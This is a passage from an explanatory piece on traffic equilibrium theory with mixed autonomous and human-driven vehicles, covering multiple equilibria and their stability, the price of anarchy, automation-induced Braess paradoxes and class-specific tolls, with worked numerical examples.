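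Lazar and colleagues also give a mirror-image example with a wider range of equilibrium delays. Road 1 has a delay of kx + y and road 2 a delay of x + ky, with k above 1 and one unit of each class. Road 1 is slower than road 2 by (k + 1)(x₁ + y₁ − 1), so every split with x₁ + y₁ = 1 is an equilibrium. Each trip then takes 1 + (k − 1)x₁, and total delay runs from 2 when all human drivers are on road 2 to 2k when they are all on road 1. With k = 3, the range is from 2 to 6.

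In the worst of these equilibria, each class is on the road where it takes up more room. Everybody would be better off if the classes swapped roads, but no traveller can gain by switching alone, because both roads take the same time.

For the two roads to mirror each other, autonomous vehicles must take less room than human-driven ones on road 1 (µ = 1/k) and more on road 2 (µ = k). That could happen if they kept short gaps on motorways and long ones on residential streets. The example also leaves out free-flow time, which makes the proportional gap in total delay look large. If each road took 10 minutes when empty and k were 3, total delay would range from 22 to 26.

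A small difference between the classes' charges can eliminate all but one of these equilibria, leaving either the best or the worst, as in the earlier example with a charge on one of two roads. A later section covers tolls that use this effect.

### When flows vary and when delays vary

The number of vehicles on a road and the delay on it do not have to vary together. In the mirror-image example, each road carries one unit of traffic in every equilibrium, so a traffic counter that could not tell the classes apart would record the same count in all of them, even though travel times would differ.

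The reverse holds in Mehr and Horowitz's symmetric network, where the flow on each road can range from 0.75 to 1.25 units across equilibria but delay stays the same. The network has two identical routes of two roads each, and every road has a delay of 1 + f_h + f_a/2. One unit of each class makes the trip. In equilibrium, the weighted flow f_h + f_a/2 is 0.75 on each route. For example, one route can carry all the autonomous vehicles and a quarter of the human-driven ones, 1.25 units in all, while the other carries the remaining 0.75. Because µ is 1/2 on every road, every equilibrium has a trip time of 2 × 1.75 = 3.5 and a total delay of 7.

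Their next example has two routes from the origin to the destination, and a link road between them that creates a third. The ratio µ varies across the five roads. It is 1, 1/3, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/3, so autonomous vehicles never take more room than human-driven ones. Mehr and Horowitz computed the lowest and highest total delay at equilibrium for every autonomous share of the traffic. The two delays are equal when all the vehicles are of one kind, and differ for every mix of the two.

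The delay functions used so far do not capture traffic jams, which may add equilibria. *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021) lets each road be either free-flowing or congested. Its model has a continuum of equilibria for any demand that the network can carry, and these equilibria can use different sets of roads.

### Can the shape of the network guarantee uniqueness?

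Multiple equilibria can arise even when µ is the same on every road, if the classes' costs respond differently to congestion. Milchtaich studied travellers who share an origin and a destination, and allowed each class any strictly increasing cost function on each road. He found that the shape of the network determines whether multiple equilibria are possible.

Each class's equilibrium cost is always unique if the network is "nearly parallel" or consists of such networks joined end to end. A nearly parallel network has a single route, two parallel routes, or two parallel routes with one or more extra paths that all join the same two points. Any other network contains one of four small "forbidden" networks, and some choice of cost functions gives it several equilibria with different costs.

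One forbidden network has two roads in parallel, followed by another two in parallel, with a bypass around all four. Milchtaich considers three classes of travellers on this network. Everyone's cost is 18/7 in one equilibrium and 24/7, a third higher, in another. A different forbidden network has two equilibria, with average costs of 2.10 and 2.22. In both, any traveller who switched routes would be strictly worse off.

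*The uniqueness property for networks with several origin-destination pairs* (Meunier and Pradeau, 2012) extends this work to travellers with different origins and destinations. On a ring road, every trip can go clockwise or anticlockwise. Meunier and Pradeau proved that equilibrium flows are unique for all increasing cost functions if and only if at most two of the possible routes use any stretch of road in the same direction. Nine basic networks and their simple variants satisfy this condition. On any other ring, even affine costs can produce two equilibria with different flows.

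These guarantees do not cover a µ that varies by road, because Milchtaich's model gives each vehicle the same weight on every road. In his classification, two parallel roads are about the safest network for unique equilibrium delays, yet the examples above have a range of delays on such a network. Mehr and Horowitz's five-road network is also nearly parallel.

If µ may vary freely, no network with a choice of routes can guarantee unique delays. We can recreate the mirror-image example using two routes that separate once and rejoin. We put the mirror-image delays on one road in each of the separate parts, give the other roads on these routes constant delays that keep the routes balanced, and make all remaining roads very slow. To guarantee uniqueness, we would have to restrict the delays or the ratios.

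### Which equilibrium would traffic reach?

When there are several equilibria, some may be unstable, meaning that a small disturbance would move traffic away from them. The lecture slides *Link interactions* give an example with one class. Traffic on the shorter of two paths must give way to traffic on the longer one, so the delay on the shorter path depends on both flows. The example has three equilibria, and only two are stable to small changes in flow.

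Iryo and Watling analyse two classes of traveller choosing between two routes, assuming only that travellers move from worse options to better ones. They consider how much one more vehicle on a route deters members of its own class and members of the other class, then compare the product of the two own-class effects with the product of the two cross-class effects.

If the own-class product is larger and all the effects come from congestion, there is a single stable equilibrium, in which the classes may share both routes. If the cross-class product is larger, a mixed equilibrium is unstable and the classes tend to separate. Iryo and Watling suggest that this could happen to cars and bicycles if they hinder each other much more than they hinder their own kind.

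Mixed autonomy falls exactly between these two cases. Both classes respond to the same difference in delay. For everybody, one more human-driven vehicle changes that difference by p, and one more autonomous vehicle changes it by q. Both products are therefore p × q. Iryo and Watling exclude this borderline case from their classification. Fixed charges and different values of time leave the two products equal, because they affect both equally or not at all.

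On the borderline, the outcome can depend on where traffic starts and on who reacts first. Suppose all traffic starts on road 1 of the mirror-image pair with k = 3, so road 1 takes 4 and road 2 takes 0.

- If both classes leave at the same rate, half of each class ends up on each road and every trip takes 2.
- If autonomous vehicles react much faster, they all move to road 2 before the human drivers respond. Both roads then take 3, and nobody has a reason to move again.
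- If human drivers react much faster, they all move instead, and every trip takes 1.

Traffic then has no tendency to move from one equilibrium to another. If a few human drivers swapped roads with as many autonomous vehicles, the delays would still be equal and the new split would persist.

*On stability of users equilibria in heterogeneous routing games* (Cianfanelli and Como, 2019) studies a different adjustment process, in which travellers keep reconsidering their routes and usually choose a quick one, but with some random error. On parallel routes, or on sets of parallel routes joined end to end, traffic always converges to the same point. As the errors become small, this point approaches an equilibrium in which each class spreads evenly over any routes that are equally good for it. On a more complicated network with two quite different equilibria, the starting point determines which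 one traffic ends up near when the errors are small.

Their classes perceive delays differently but take up the same amount of road, so the theorem does not directly cover mixed autonomy. But if two classes make the same trip and there are no charges, this process leads both to divide among the routes in the same proportions, because they see the same delays and make the same kind of errors. Each road then has the same share of autonomous vehicles as the traffic as a whole, and its delay depends only on its total flow. The problem reduces to one with a single class of average vehicles, and the delays are unique. In the mirror-image example, every trip takes 2 however traffic is initially split between the routes.

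The two processes differ in what people do when the roads are equally quick. In the first, they stay on their current road, so the outcome depends on where they started. In the second, they keep choosing afresh, which gradually mixes the classes. Habit makes the first assumption more plausible, and navigation apps that pick at random between equally good routes would make the second more plausible.

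Small advantages of travelling with one's own class could also matter. For example, two identical trucks driving close together at 70 kilometres an hour can save 4.7% to 7.7% of their fuel, according to *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions*. If autonomous vehicles save a little energy on roads where there are more of them, their own-class congestion effect is weaker, which favours separation. In the mirror-image example, the even mix is then unstable and the best and worst equilibria are both stable, so traffic that settled into the worst one would stay there.

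*A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (2025) also allows for economies of scale, which can produce several equilibria. It tests their stability under a broad family of adjustment processes, in which travellers on balance move towards better options and stop only at an equilibrium. The test therefore does not rely on one particular process, but more than one equilibrium may still be stable.

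### What a forecast can say

If there are several equilibria, a forecaster can report the whole range of total delay or add a theory of how traffic adjusts. The table compares these approaches for three pairs of parallel roads. The first pair resembles the motorway and the city street, with µ = 0.4 and µ = 0.5. Each road has a delay of 10 minutes plus its weighted flow, and there are 10 vehicles of each class.

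| Roads | Lowest total delay | Highest total delay | Total delay if both classes split in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 0.4 and 0.5 | 340 | 350 | 345 |
| 3x + y and 3x + 2y | 22.5 | 30 | 25.7 |
| Mirror image, k = 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

For the first pair, the highest figure is only 3% above the lowest, which is probably less than the error in most demand forecasts. The range is wide when the ratios differ a lot and congestion accounts for most of the travel time, so how much multiplicity matters in practice depends on measured following distances on different kinds of road.

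On a large network, even finding the range is difficult. A program that searches for an equilibrium stops when it finds one, and a search from another starting point may find a different one. This is a particular problem when planners compare two scenarios. If a model gives 350 minutes without a new policy and 340 with it, the policy may have saved 10 minutes, or the range may be unchanged and the program may have found a different equilibrium within it. Mehr and Horowitz make the same point about raising the autonomous share, whose effect on total delay depends on which equilibrium traffic is in. Comparing the two ranges avoids this mistake. If they overlap, planners need a theory of adjustment to establish that the policy helps.

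## How much time selfish routing can waste, and when more automation makes it worse

When all travellers choose their own quickest routes, a planner can compare the resulting equilibrium with the optimum, or with the equilibrium before any vehicles were autonomous. The two comparisons can give very different results because automation also changes the optimum.

In an example from Lazar and colleagues, road 1 always takes 1 unit of time and road 2 takes (4x + y)/3, where x is its human-driven flow and y its autonomous flow. An autonomous vehicle adds a quarter as much delay on road 2 as a human-driven one. There are 1.5 units of traffic. If all of it is human-driven, half takes each road and every trip takes 1 unit of time. If 1 unit of the traffic becomes autonomous, all the traffic ends up on road 2 and every trip still takes 1 unit of time, because vehicles from road 1 have filled the room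 that automation made.

A planner could now send the remaining human drivers to road 1 and the autonomous vehicles to road 2, where the delay would fall to 1/3.

| Traffic | Total delay at equilibrium | Total delay at the optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human-driven | 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| Two-thirds autonomous | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.8 |

Nobody's trip has become slower, yet the gap between what happens and what could happen is much wider.

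### Why the waste has no general limit

With one class of vehicle and affine delay, the price of anarchy is 4/3. Lazar and colleagues show that with two classes, the price of anarchy has no upper bound if autonomous vehicles can take up arbitrarily little room.

Road 1 again takes 1. Road 2 takes ζx, where ζ is at least 1 and x is the human-driven traffic on that road, so autonomous vehicles add nothing to the delay. There are 1/ζ units of human-driven traffic and 1 unit of autonomous traffic. Road 2 is quicker than road 1 until all the human drivers are on it, so they all take it and its delay reaches 1. Every trip then takes 1, and total delay is 1/ζ + 1. A planner would send the human drivers to road 1, where their trips would still take 1, and the autonomous vehicles to road 2, where theirs would take no time. Total delay would be 1/ζ. The ratio of total delay under selfish routing to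 total delay under the planner is therefore ζ + 1.

With ζ = 99, human drivers are 1% of the traffic, and total delay at equilibrium is 100 times the optimum. The human drivers gain nothing by being on road 2, but they account for all the delay there.

The effect isn't specific to cars. *Price of Anarchy with Heterogeneous Latency Functions* (2014) had already found that, in networks with several types of traffic, the price of anarchy is worse when delay depends on the flow of each type separately than when it depends only on total flow.

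### Two upper bounds

Real vehicles always take up some room, so the degree of asymmetry k is finite. Lazar and colleagues prove two bounds on the price of anarchy in terms of k and σ, the highest power in any road's delay function (1 for affine delay and 4 for the Bureau of Public Roads' usual formula). Both bounds hold for any network, any number of origin-destination pairs and either of their capacity models.

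The more direct proof extends the one-class argument by José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses from the first section. That argument shows that the equilibrium total exceeds the optimum total by at most the sum, over all roads, of each road's optimal flow times the fall in its delay from equilibrium to optimum. When delay is affine, this sum is at most a quarter of the equilibrium total.

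With two classes, the extra term can be k times as large, because a planner can replace vehicles that take up a lot of room with ones that take up little. Suppose a road with delay kx + y carries 1 unit of human-driven traffic at equilibrium. Its delay and total delay are then both k. If the planner sends k/2 units of autonomous traffic there instead, the delay is k/2. The extra term is k/2 × (k − k/2) = k²/4, which is k/4 of the road's equilibrium total. So the equilibrium total is at most the optimum total plus k/4 of itself, and the price of anarchy is at most 4/(4 − k).

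For steeper delay functions, the quarter becomes

ξ(σ) = σ(σ + 1)^(−(σ+1)/σ),

which is about 0.535 for σ = 4. The direct bound is then 1/(1 − kξ). It ceases to apply when kξ reaches 1, because the extra term could then be as large as the equilibrium total itself. This happens at k = 4 for affine delay, but at only about k = 1.87 for degree 4.

The other proof works for any k. It merges the two classes into one, in three steps.

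1. Take an equilibrium and give each road a new delay function that depends only on its total number of vehicles. The function counts vehicles of the class that takes more room first, up to their number at equilibrium, and counts any further vehicles as the class that takes less. At the equilibrium flow, it gives the road's true delay, so the same routing is an equilibrium of the merged network.
2. Apply the one-class argument to the merged network. Its equilibrium total is at most 1/(1 − ξ) times its optimum total. The order of counting matters here, because putting the space-hungry vehicles first makes the curve bend upwards less, and less upward bend means less possible waste.
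3. Compare the merged network with the real one. At worst, the merged function treats every vehicle as taking k times its true room, which multiplies the delay by at most k^σ. The merged optimum is therefore at most k^σ times the real optimum.

These steps give the merging bound, k^σ/(1 − ξ). When k = 1, both bounds reduce to the known one-class results, 4/3 for affine delay and 2.15 for degree 4.

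### How close the bounds are to the worst known networks

The mirror-image roads of the previous section are the worst known cases when each class takes more room than the other on one of the roads. If we raise their delays, kx + y and x + ky, to the power σ, the worst equilibrium has k^σ times the total delay of the optimum.

In the case of one-way asymmetry, autonomous vehicles never take more room than human-driven ones. The worst affine example from Lazar and colleagues generalizes the two-road example that opened this section. It has 1/√k units of human-driven traffic for each unit of autonomous traffic, and its ratio is 1 + k/(2√k + 1), which is about √k/2 for large k.

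A similar one-way example works for degree 4. Suppose road 1 has a constant delay of 1 and road 2 has a delay of ((3x + y)/1.75)^4, where x and y are the amounts of human-driven and autonomous traffic on road 2. With 0.25 units of human-driven traffic and 1 unit of autonomous traffic in total, everyone takes road 2 at equilibrium, and the total delay is 1.25. Sending the human drivers to road 1 would cut the total to 0.36, so the ratio is about 3.5.

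| Delay | k | Direct bound | Merging bound | Worst known case, asymmetry both ways | Worst known case, asymmetry one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.52 |
| Affine | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Degree 4 | 2 | does not apply | 34 | 16 | at least 2.9 |
| Degree 4 | 3 | does not apply | 174 | 81 | at least 3.5 |

For affine delay with k = 2, the direct bound equals the worst two-way case, so improving it requires further assumptions. The direct bound is the smaller of the two affine bounds between k = 1 and k = 3, and the merging bound is smaller above 3. The merging bound is only 4/3 times the worst two-way case for affine delay and 2.15 times for degree 4, so its growth with k is unavoidable if the asymmetry can run in both directions.

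The optimum is also an equilibrium in these two-way cases, so all of the waste comes from traffic settling into a worse one. If the classes mixed evenly on both roads, the affine ratio would be (k + 1)/2 instead of k.

Lazar and colleagues do not determine exactly how much time selfish routing can waste on one-way networks. For affine delay with k = 2, the worst-case ratio of selfish to optimal total travel time is between 1.52 and 2, a range narrow enough to be of some use to a road authority. For degree 4 with k = 3, the ratio is between 3.5 and 174, a range far too wide to guide policy.

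The worst cases also leave out free-flow time. Suppose two mirror-image roads follow the Bureau's formula with k = 2, and each road is exactly at capacity when it carries the class that suits it. A trip then takes 1.15 times as long as on an empty road, or 3.4 times as long if the classes swap roads. The ratio between the two is about 3, compared with 16 when free-flow time is left out. At half that traffic, the ratio falls to 1.14.

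The bound on waste also depends on the delay function. Qiao, De Jonge and colleagues (2024), in *Price of Anarchy of Traffic Assignment with Exponential Cost Functions*, compared the Bureau's formula with an exponential one for a single class of vehicle. The exponential function gave a smaller bound when traffic was below road capacity, and it closely matched delays in real-world data. A large theoretical estimate of waste may therefore be partly due to the choice of delay function.

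The finite bounds apply only while roads stay out of the jammed state. If the model lets roads jam, the price of anarchy is infinite, which Lazar and colleagues prove with a single road. A very low flow can mean either a few vehicles moving freely or a packed road that barely moves, and the delay in the packed state grows without limit as the flow approaches zero. Selfish routing doesn't cause this infinite ratio, because travellers on a single road have no choice of route.

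All these bounds assume that both classes choose routes selfishly. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) obtains a smaller bound for affine delay when a planner routes the autonomous vehicles.

### Waste measured in extra traffic

Lazar and colleagues also measure the waste by traffic volume. They prove that total delay at equilibrium never exceeds that of the best possible routing of 1 + kξ(σ) times as many vehicles of each class. For k = 3 and degree 4, this factor is about 2.6, so a planner who controlled every vehicle could serve at most about 2.6 times as much traffic with the same total delay.

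The bound of 2.6 times as much traffic sounds much milder than the bound of 174 times the delay, partly because delay rises so steeply at degree 4 that a modest change in traffic changes it greatly. On the mirror-image roads with k = 3, the worst equilibrium has 81 times the total delay of the optimum. Optimal routing of only 2.4 times as much traffic would have the same total delay, since 2.4 to the fifth power is about 81 (the fourth power for the delay per vehicle, times the number of vehicles). The worst known case therefore comes close to the bound of 2.6 on traffic but reaches less than half the bound of 174 on delay.

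For affine delay, the factor is 1 + k/4. It is exact at k = 4, where optimally routing twice the traffic on the mirror-image roads gives the same total delay as the worst equilibrium with the original traffic. The result also holds for larger k, unlike the direct bound on the price of anarchy. With one class, the factor is 1.25 for affine delay and 1.53 for degree 4.

### How automation can slow everyone down

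The other comparison is with traffic before automation. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's trip longer when travellers choose their own routes. Mehr and Horowitz point out that autonomous vehicles can have the same effect on an existing network, because shorter gaps between vehicles increase the capacity of some roads, as widening them would.

In a small example network, one unit of traffic travels from S to T through junction A, junction B, or both. The roads from S to A and from B to T each have a delay equal to their flow, while the roads from A to T and from S to B always have a delay of 1. A link road from A to B allows a third route that uses both of the congestible roads.

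Let z be the flow on the link. The remaining traffic divides equally between the other two routes, so each congestible road carries (1 + z)/2. A trip that avoids the link takes 1 + (1 + z)/2. A trip over the link takes 1 + z plus the delay on the link itself.

Suppose the link's delay is 2z if all vehicles are human-driven and z/2 if all are autonomous, while both classes take up the same room everywhere else. With human drivers only, the routes take equally long at z = 1/5, and every trip takes 1.6. With autonomous vehicles only, the routes take equally long at z = 1/2, and every trip takes 1.75.

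Vehicles that switch to the link leave a road with constant delay and add to the flow on a second congestible road. More vehicles switch when the link is quicker, and they add more delay elsewhere than they save on the link. Without the link, every trip would take 1.5, which is also the optimum in both cases because a planner would leave the link empty.

Partial automation can lengthen trips as much as full automation does. If half the traffic is autonomous and all the autonomous vehicles take the link, trips already take 1.75. But the network has other equilibria at that share, and if only human drivers use the link, trips still take 1.6.

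The harm arises only when automation benefits the link much more than the other roads. If full automation also saves room on the two congestible roads, trips take longer than the original 1.6 only when an autonomous vehicle needs more than two-thirds of a human-driven vehicle's room on those roads. If the link had the earlier motorway's capacity ratio of 0.4 and the other roads had the city street's ratio of 0.5, the trip time would fall to 1.43.

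In a similar example that Mehr and Horowitz computed with 6 units of traffic, total delay rises from 504.3 to 518.6 when a tenth of the vehicles become autonomous and save room only on the link. These totals are correct only if an autonomous vehicle takes up one-fiftieth as much room on that link as a human-driven one, but the capacities printed with the example imply one-half. With one-half, total delay would start at 544.8 and rise to at most 547.0.

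In a further version, autonomous vehicles save some room on every road, and Mehr and Horowitz report that total delay is higher with full automation than with none. This result also depends on the fiftyfold difference. With the printed capacities, full automation would lower total delay slightly, from 544.8 to 542.5. As the two-thirds threshold shows, automation can increase total delay even when it saves room on every road, but a large effect requires a large difference between roads.

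Braess's paradox may be common. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026), which reviews the literature, cites a 2006 proof by Gregory Valiant and Tim Roughgarden that it is likely to occur in large random networks. That proof is about adding or removing roads, so it is little evidence of how often the uneven space savings of autonomous vehicles would trigger the paradox in a real city. Colombo and colleagues describe a version with cars and trucks, where a new road open to both makes everyone's trip longer. They note that a road that directly affects only one type of vehicle can still indirectly affect the others.

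### Networks where automation cannot add delay

On parallel roads without charges, automation cannot increase travel time as long as autonomous vehicles never take up more room than human-driven ones. If travel time increased, every road would be slower than the roads in use were before. Each of those previously used roads would then have to carry more vehicles than before, because no vehicle takes up more room than a human-driven one. That is impossible because the total number of vehicles is fixed. The result holds even if µ differs between roads.

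Two parallel roads can therefore have a high price of anarchy without any risk that automation will make traffic worse. Automation can slow everyone down only when routes overlap, as they do in Braess's network.

Mehr and Horowitz prove that total delay never rises as the autonomous share α increases if all travellers share one origin and one destination, and µ is the same on every road and at most 1. This holds for networks of any shape.

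The proof uses the weighted flows from the section on a common µ. With r vehicles in all, the network behaves like one with a single class and a demand of r(1 − α + αµ). Raising the autonomous share α reduces this demand, as taking vehicles off the road would. A 1978 theorem by Michael Hall shows that when a one-class network has only one demand, reducing it never makes the trip longer. The number of real vehicles stays at r, so total delay cannot rise either. Automation cannot cause Braess's paradox here because the paradox comes from improving some roads more than others, which a common µ rules out.

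The guarantee covers networks without charges. It can fail when charges differ by class, even on two parallel roads with a common µ. Take the earlier roads A and B, with delays of 10 + x and 20 + x minutes and µ = 1/2, and suppose only autonomous vehicles pay a charge of 10 minutes on A. Increasing the number of autonomous vehicles from 17 to 20 out of 30 raises total delay from 783.5 to 800 minutes. In this range, all human drivers use A, the quicker road, and all autonomous vehicles use B, so each vehicle that becomes autonomous moves to the slower road. Both totals are still below the 900 minutes with no autonomous vehicles.

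### Travellers with different origins and destinations

With several origin-destination pairs, a common µ no longer ensures that more automation won't increase total delay. Mehr and Horowitz show this with a network that Caroline Fisk devised in 1979 for a related paradox, in which reducing traffic between one origin and destination increases total delay.

Three towns, A, B and C, have one-way roads from A to B, from B to C and directly from A to C. The delay on each of the first two roads equals that road's flow, and the delay on the direct road is 90 plus its flow. Seventeen vehicles travel from A to B, 90 from B to C and 20 from A to C. Only the last group can choose between driving directly and going through B.

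Suppose all vehicles are human-driven at first, and then the 17 going from A to B become autonomous and take a quarter of the room.

| Trip | Vehicles | Delay before | Delay after | Change in total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 | −144.5 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 | +382.5 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 | −85 |
| All | 127 | | | +153 |

The autonomous vehicles free up room on the road from A to B. The A-to-C traffic going through B then rises from 1 unit to 5.25, which adds to the traffic on the busy road from B to C. Delay rises by 4.25 for each of the 90 vehicles on that road, and their combined loss is more than everyone else gains. Total delay rises 1.4%, from 10,676 to 10,829.

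Mehr and Horowitz suggest that something like this could happen if a high-income neighbourhood adopted autonomous vehicles first. In the example, the new owners nearly halve their travel time, while people who still drive themselves and never use the improved road are worse off.

The example depends on uneven adoption. If the autonomous share is the same for every trip and µ is the same on every road, more automation cannot raise total delay, however many origins and destinations there are. This is because, when demands change in a one-class network without charges, the sum over all trips of the change in demand times the change in travel time is never negative. Equal adoption shrinks all the weighted demands by the same factor, so the sum of travel times, weighted by the real number of vehicles on each trip, cannot increase. If every vehicle in the three-town example became autonomous, total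 delay would fall to about 3,370.

### Limits on the damage

Mehr and Horowitz define the "price of vehicle autonomy" as the largest possible ratio of total delay with autonomous vehicles to total delay without them. If µ is the same on every road, this ratio is at most 4/3 for affine delay functions and 2.151 for delay functions with powers up to 4, whatever the pattern of adoption.

These are the one-class limits on the price of anarchy, and the proof is similar. If delays stayed at their values in the new equilibrium but everybody took the routes they used when all vehicles were human-driven, the total delay would be no lower, because travellers were already on their quickest routes at those delays. With affine delay, the new total is then, by the one-class argument, at most the old total plus a quarter of the new total counted in weighted flow. Counting in weighted flow can only make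 a total smaller, so the new total is at most 4/3 of the old one. Mehr and Horowitz do not know whether any network reaches this limit, and the three-town example is far below it.

*Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2019) proves that, when µ varies between roads, automation can multiply total delay by at most k^σ/(1 − ξ), provided that autonomous vehicles never take more room than human-driven ones. This factor is the merging bound, which limits how much worse the equilibrium after automation can be than the optimum after automation. That optimum is no worse than the optimum before automation, because a planner could keep every vehicle on its old route without slowing any road. The optimum before automation is, in turn, no worse than the equilibrium before automation.

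The same chain works with the direct bound where that is smaller, so affine delay with k = 2 gives a limit of 2. But if the bound used is loose, the resulting limit is loose too. In the Braess network above, k is 4 and the limit is 5.33, but the trip time rises by only 9%. Changing only the link's delay function in that network, while keeping the fourfold saving of room, would never make the rise exceed about 10%. A tighter limit would have to account for the network's layout, since on parallel roads without charges the rise is zero for any k.

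## Theory: which charges restore the optimum

With one class of vehicle, marginal-cost tolls make the optimum an equilibrium and rule out any worse equilibrium. With two classes, it is still easy to make the optimum an equilibrium, but harder to rule out worse ones. Whether charges can do so depends on the shape of the delay functions and on whether the authority may charge the two classes differently.

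### A separate toll for each class

One more vehicle on a road slows every vehicle already there, and a human-driven one usually slows them more than an autonomous one. Mehr and Horowitz therefore set two tolls on each road:

τ_h = N × ∂t/∂f_h and τ_a = N × ∂t/∂f_a.

Here N = f_h + f_a is the number of vehicles on the road, and the derivatives are the rates at which the road's delay rises as vehicles of each class join, all evaluated at the optimum. N counts vehicles rather than road space because a vehicle that takes up little room loses as much time in a queue as any other.

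If delay depends on the weighted flow f_h + µf_a, adding an autonomous vehicle increases delay µ times as much as adding a human-driven one. Its charge should therefore be µ times as high, or τ_a = µτ_h. This is the rule described earlier as a price for road space.

In the earlier two-road example, road A takes 10 + x minutes and road B takes 20 + x, where x is the human-driven flow on that road plus half the autonomous flow. The optimum puts all 20 autonomous vehicles on A and all 10 human-driven ones on B. Adding a human-driven vehicle to a road delays everyone on it by a minute, and adding an autonomous one delays them by half a minute.

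| | Road A | Road B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at the optimum | 20 autonomous | 10 human-driven |
| Delay | 20 | 30 |
| Toll for a human-driven vehicle | 20 | 10 |
| Toll for an autonomous vehicle | 10 | 5 |
| Route cost for a human driver | 40 | 40 |
| Route cost for an autonomous vehicle | 30 | 35 |

Human drivers are indifferent between the roads, and autonomous vehicles strictly prefer A. Total delay is 700, compared with 750 without tolls. On parallel roads, only the difference between the roads' tolls affects routing, so the earlier charges of 10 and 5 on road A alone produce the same routing but collect 100 instead of 300.

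Tolls of this kind make the optimum an equilibrium on any network. Adding a vehicle to a route raises total delay by that vehicle's own delay plus the delay it causes others, which equals the route's delay plus its tolls. At the optimum, no small shift of vehicles can lower total delay, so no one can reduce their own delay plus tolls by switching routes. Mehr and Horowitz's proof allows µ to differ between roads, but it shows only that the optimum is one of the equilibria.

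If µ is the same on every road, the other equilibria also have the least possible total delay. Mehr and Horowitz prove this by noting that one equilibrium is the optimum and that, by the earlier result, all equilibria have the same total delay when τ_a = µτ_h on every road. This holds for any number of origins and destinations and for any power in the delay formula.

### A short proof for affine delay

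*The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar and Pedarsani, 2021) proves that the same tolls work when µ varies from road to road, provided delay is affine. Let f be any equilibrium under the tolls, and let g be the optimal routing from which the authority calculated them. Let N(f) and N(g) be the number of vehicles on a road under each routing, and t(f) and t(g) the road's delay.

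1. At the delays of the equilibrium, travellers are already on their cheapest routes. Moving them all to the routes of g could not reduce what they pay altogether, so

   Σ N(f)t(f) + tolls paid in f ≤ Σ N(g)t(f) + tolls paid in g,

   where each sum runs over all roads. The first sum is the total delay at equilibrium.

2. The sum on the right equals the optimal total delay, Σ N(g)t(g), plus Σ N(g)(t(f) − t(g)).

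3. With affine delay, t(f) − t(g) is exactly the change in human-driven flow times ∂t/∂f_h, plus the change in autonomous flow times ∂t/∂f_a. Multiplying by N(g) turns these two rates into the two tolls. So Σ N(g)(t(f) − t(g)) equals the tolls paid in f minus the tolls paid in g.

4. Substitute this into the first line and all the toll terms cancel. The total delay at equilibrium is at most the total delay of g, and since g is optimal, the two are equal.

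The proof covers any network and any number of vehicle types. It does not require the equilibrium to be unique or total delay to be a convex function of the flows. Dafermos assumed convexity when she proposed these tolls in 1973, but it generally does not hold in mixed autonomy.

The argument uses the optimality of g only in the last step. So if the authority cannot find the exact optimum and calculates tolls from another routing that meets the demand, every equilibrium will still be at least as good as that routing.

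The earlier roads have delays of 3x + y and 3x + 2y, where x is now the human-driven flow on a road and y the autonomous flow. With 2 units of human-driven traffic and 3 of autonomous, total delay at equilibrium without tolls ranges from 22.5 to 30. The optimum puts the autonomous vehicles on the first road and the human drivers on the second, for a total of 21. Human drivers pay tolls of 9 on the first road and 6 on the second, while autonomous vehicles pay 3 on the first and 4 on the second. Under these tolls, the optimum is the only equilibrium.

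### Curved delay functions

Step 3 fails when delay rises increasingly steeply, as in the Bureau of Public Roads' formula. A curve that bends upwards lies above its tangent, so t(f) − t(g) can exceed what the tolls account for. If µ is the same everywhere, Mehr and Horowitz's proof still applies. For curved delay and a varying µ, they guarantee only that an optimal equilibrium exists. Lazar and colleagues leave higher powers to future work.

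The guarantee for affine delays can fail when delays are not affine. For example, suppose two parallel roads together carry 2 units of each class. The first has a delay of ((7x + 5y)/6)² and the second a delay of 9 + ((5x + y)/6)², so µ is 5/7 on the first and 1/5 on the second. The optimum puts 1 unit of each class on each road. The delays are then 4 and 10, and total delay is 28.

Both classes use both roads at the optimum, so it is an equilibrium only if both are indifferent between the roads, which requires each to pay 6 more on the first. But then every other split that makes the second road 6 slower is also an equilibrium, and total delay can be as high as about 28.25. No other fixed tolls can do better, because they would give at least one class a reason to depart from the optimum.

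The loss here is below 1%. An authority that preferred certainty could set tolls that keep all autonomous vehicles on the first road, leaving a single equilibrium with a total of about 28.07. No one has proved how large the loss can become on other networks, especially with the fourth-power formula.

### Tolls that follow the current flow

A fixed toll relies on a forecast of demand. An authority could instead adjust each road's toll for each class continuously, setting it to the current number of vehicles on the road times the current rate at which delay rises as vehicles of that class are added. To set the toll, it would need to observe only that road. With one class and the usual delay functions, such tolls lead to the optimum.

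With two classes of vehicle, flow-following tolls can fail to restore the optimum, even when delay is affine. Under these tolls, a traveller's cost on a route always equals the amount that one more vehicle of the same class would add to total delay. Traffic is therefore in equilibrium whenever moving a few vehicles of either class to another route would not lower total delay. Such an equilibrium need not be the optimum, because total delay might be much lower if vehicles of one class swapped routes with vehicles of the other.

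Suppose road 1 has a delay of 4x + y + 6 and road 2 a delay of 8x + 2y, where x is the human-driven traffic on the road and y the autonomous traffic. There is 1 unit of human-driven traffic in total and 2 of autonomous. If the human drivers are on road 2 and the autonomous vehicles on road 1, both roads take 8 and total delay is 24. The tolls on each road are 8 for human drivers and 2 for autonomous vehicles, so nobody has a reason to switch roads. If the classes swapped roads, road 1 would take 10, road 2 would take 4, and total delay would be 18.

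Fixed tolls calculated at that better routing would rule out the worse one. Human drivers would pay 4 on road 1 and 16 on road 2, while autonomous vehicles would pay 1 on road 1 and 4 on road 2.

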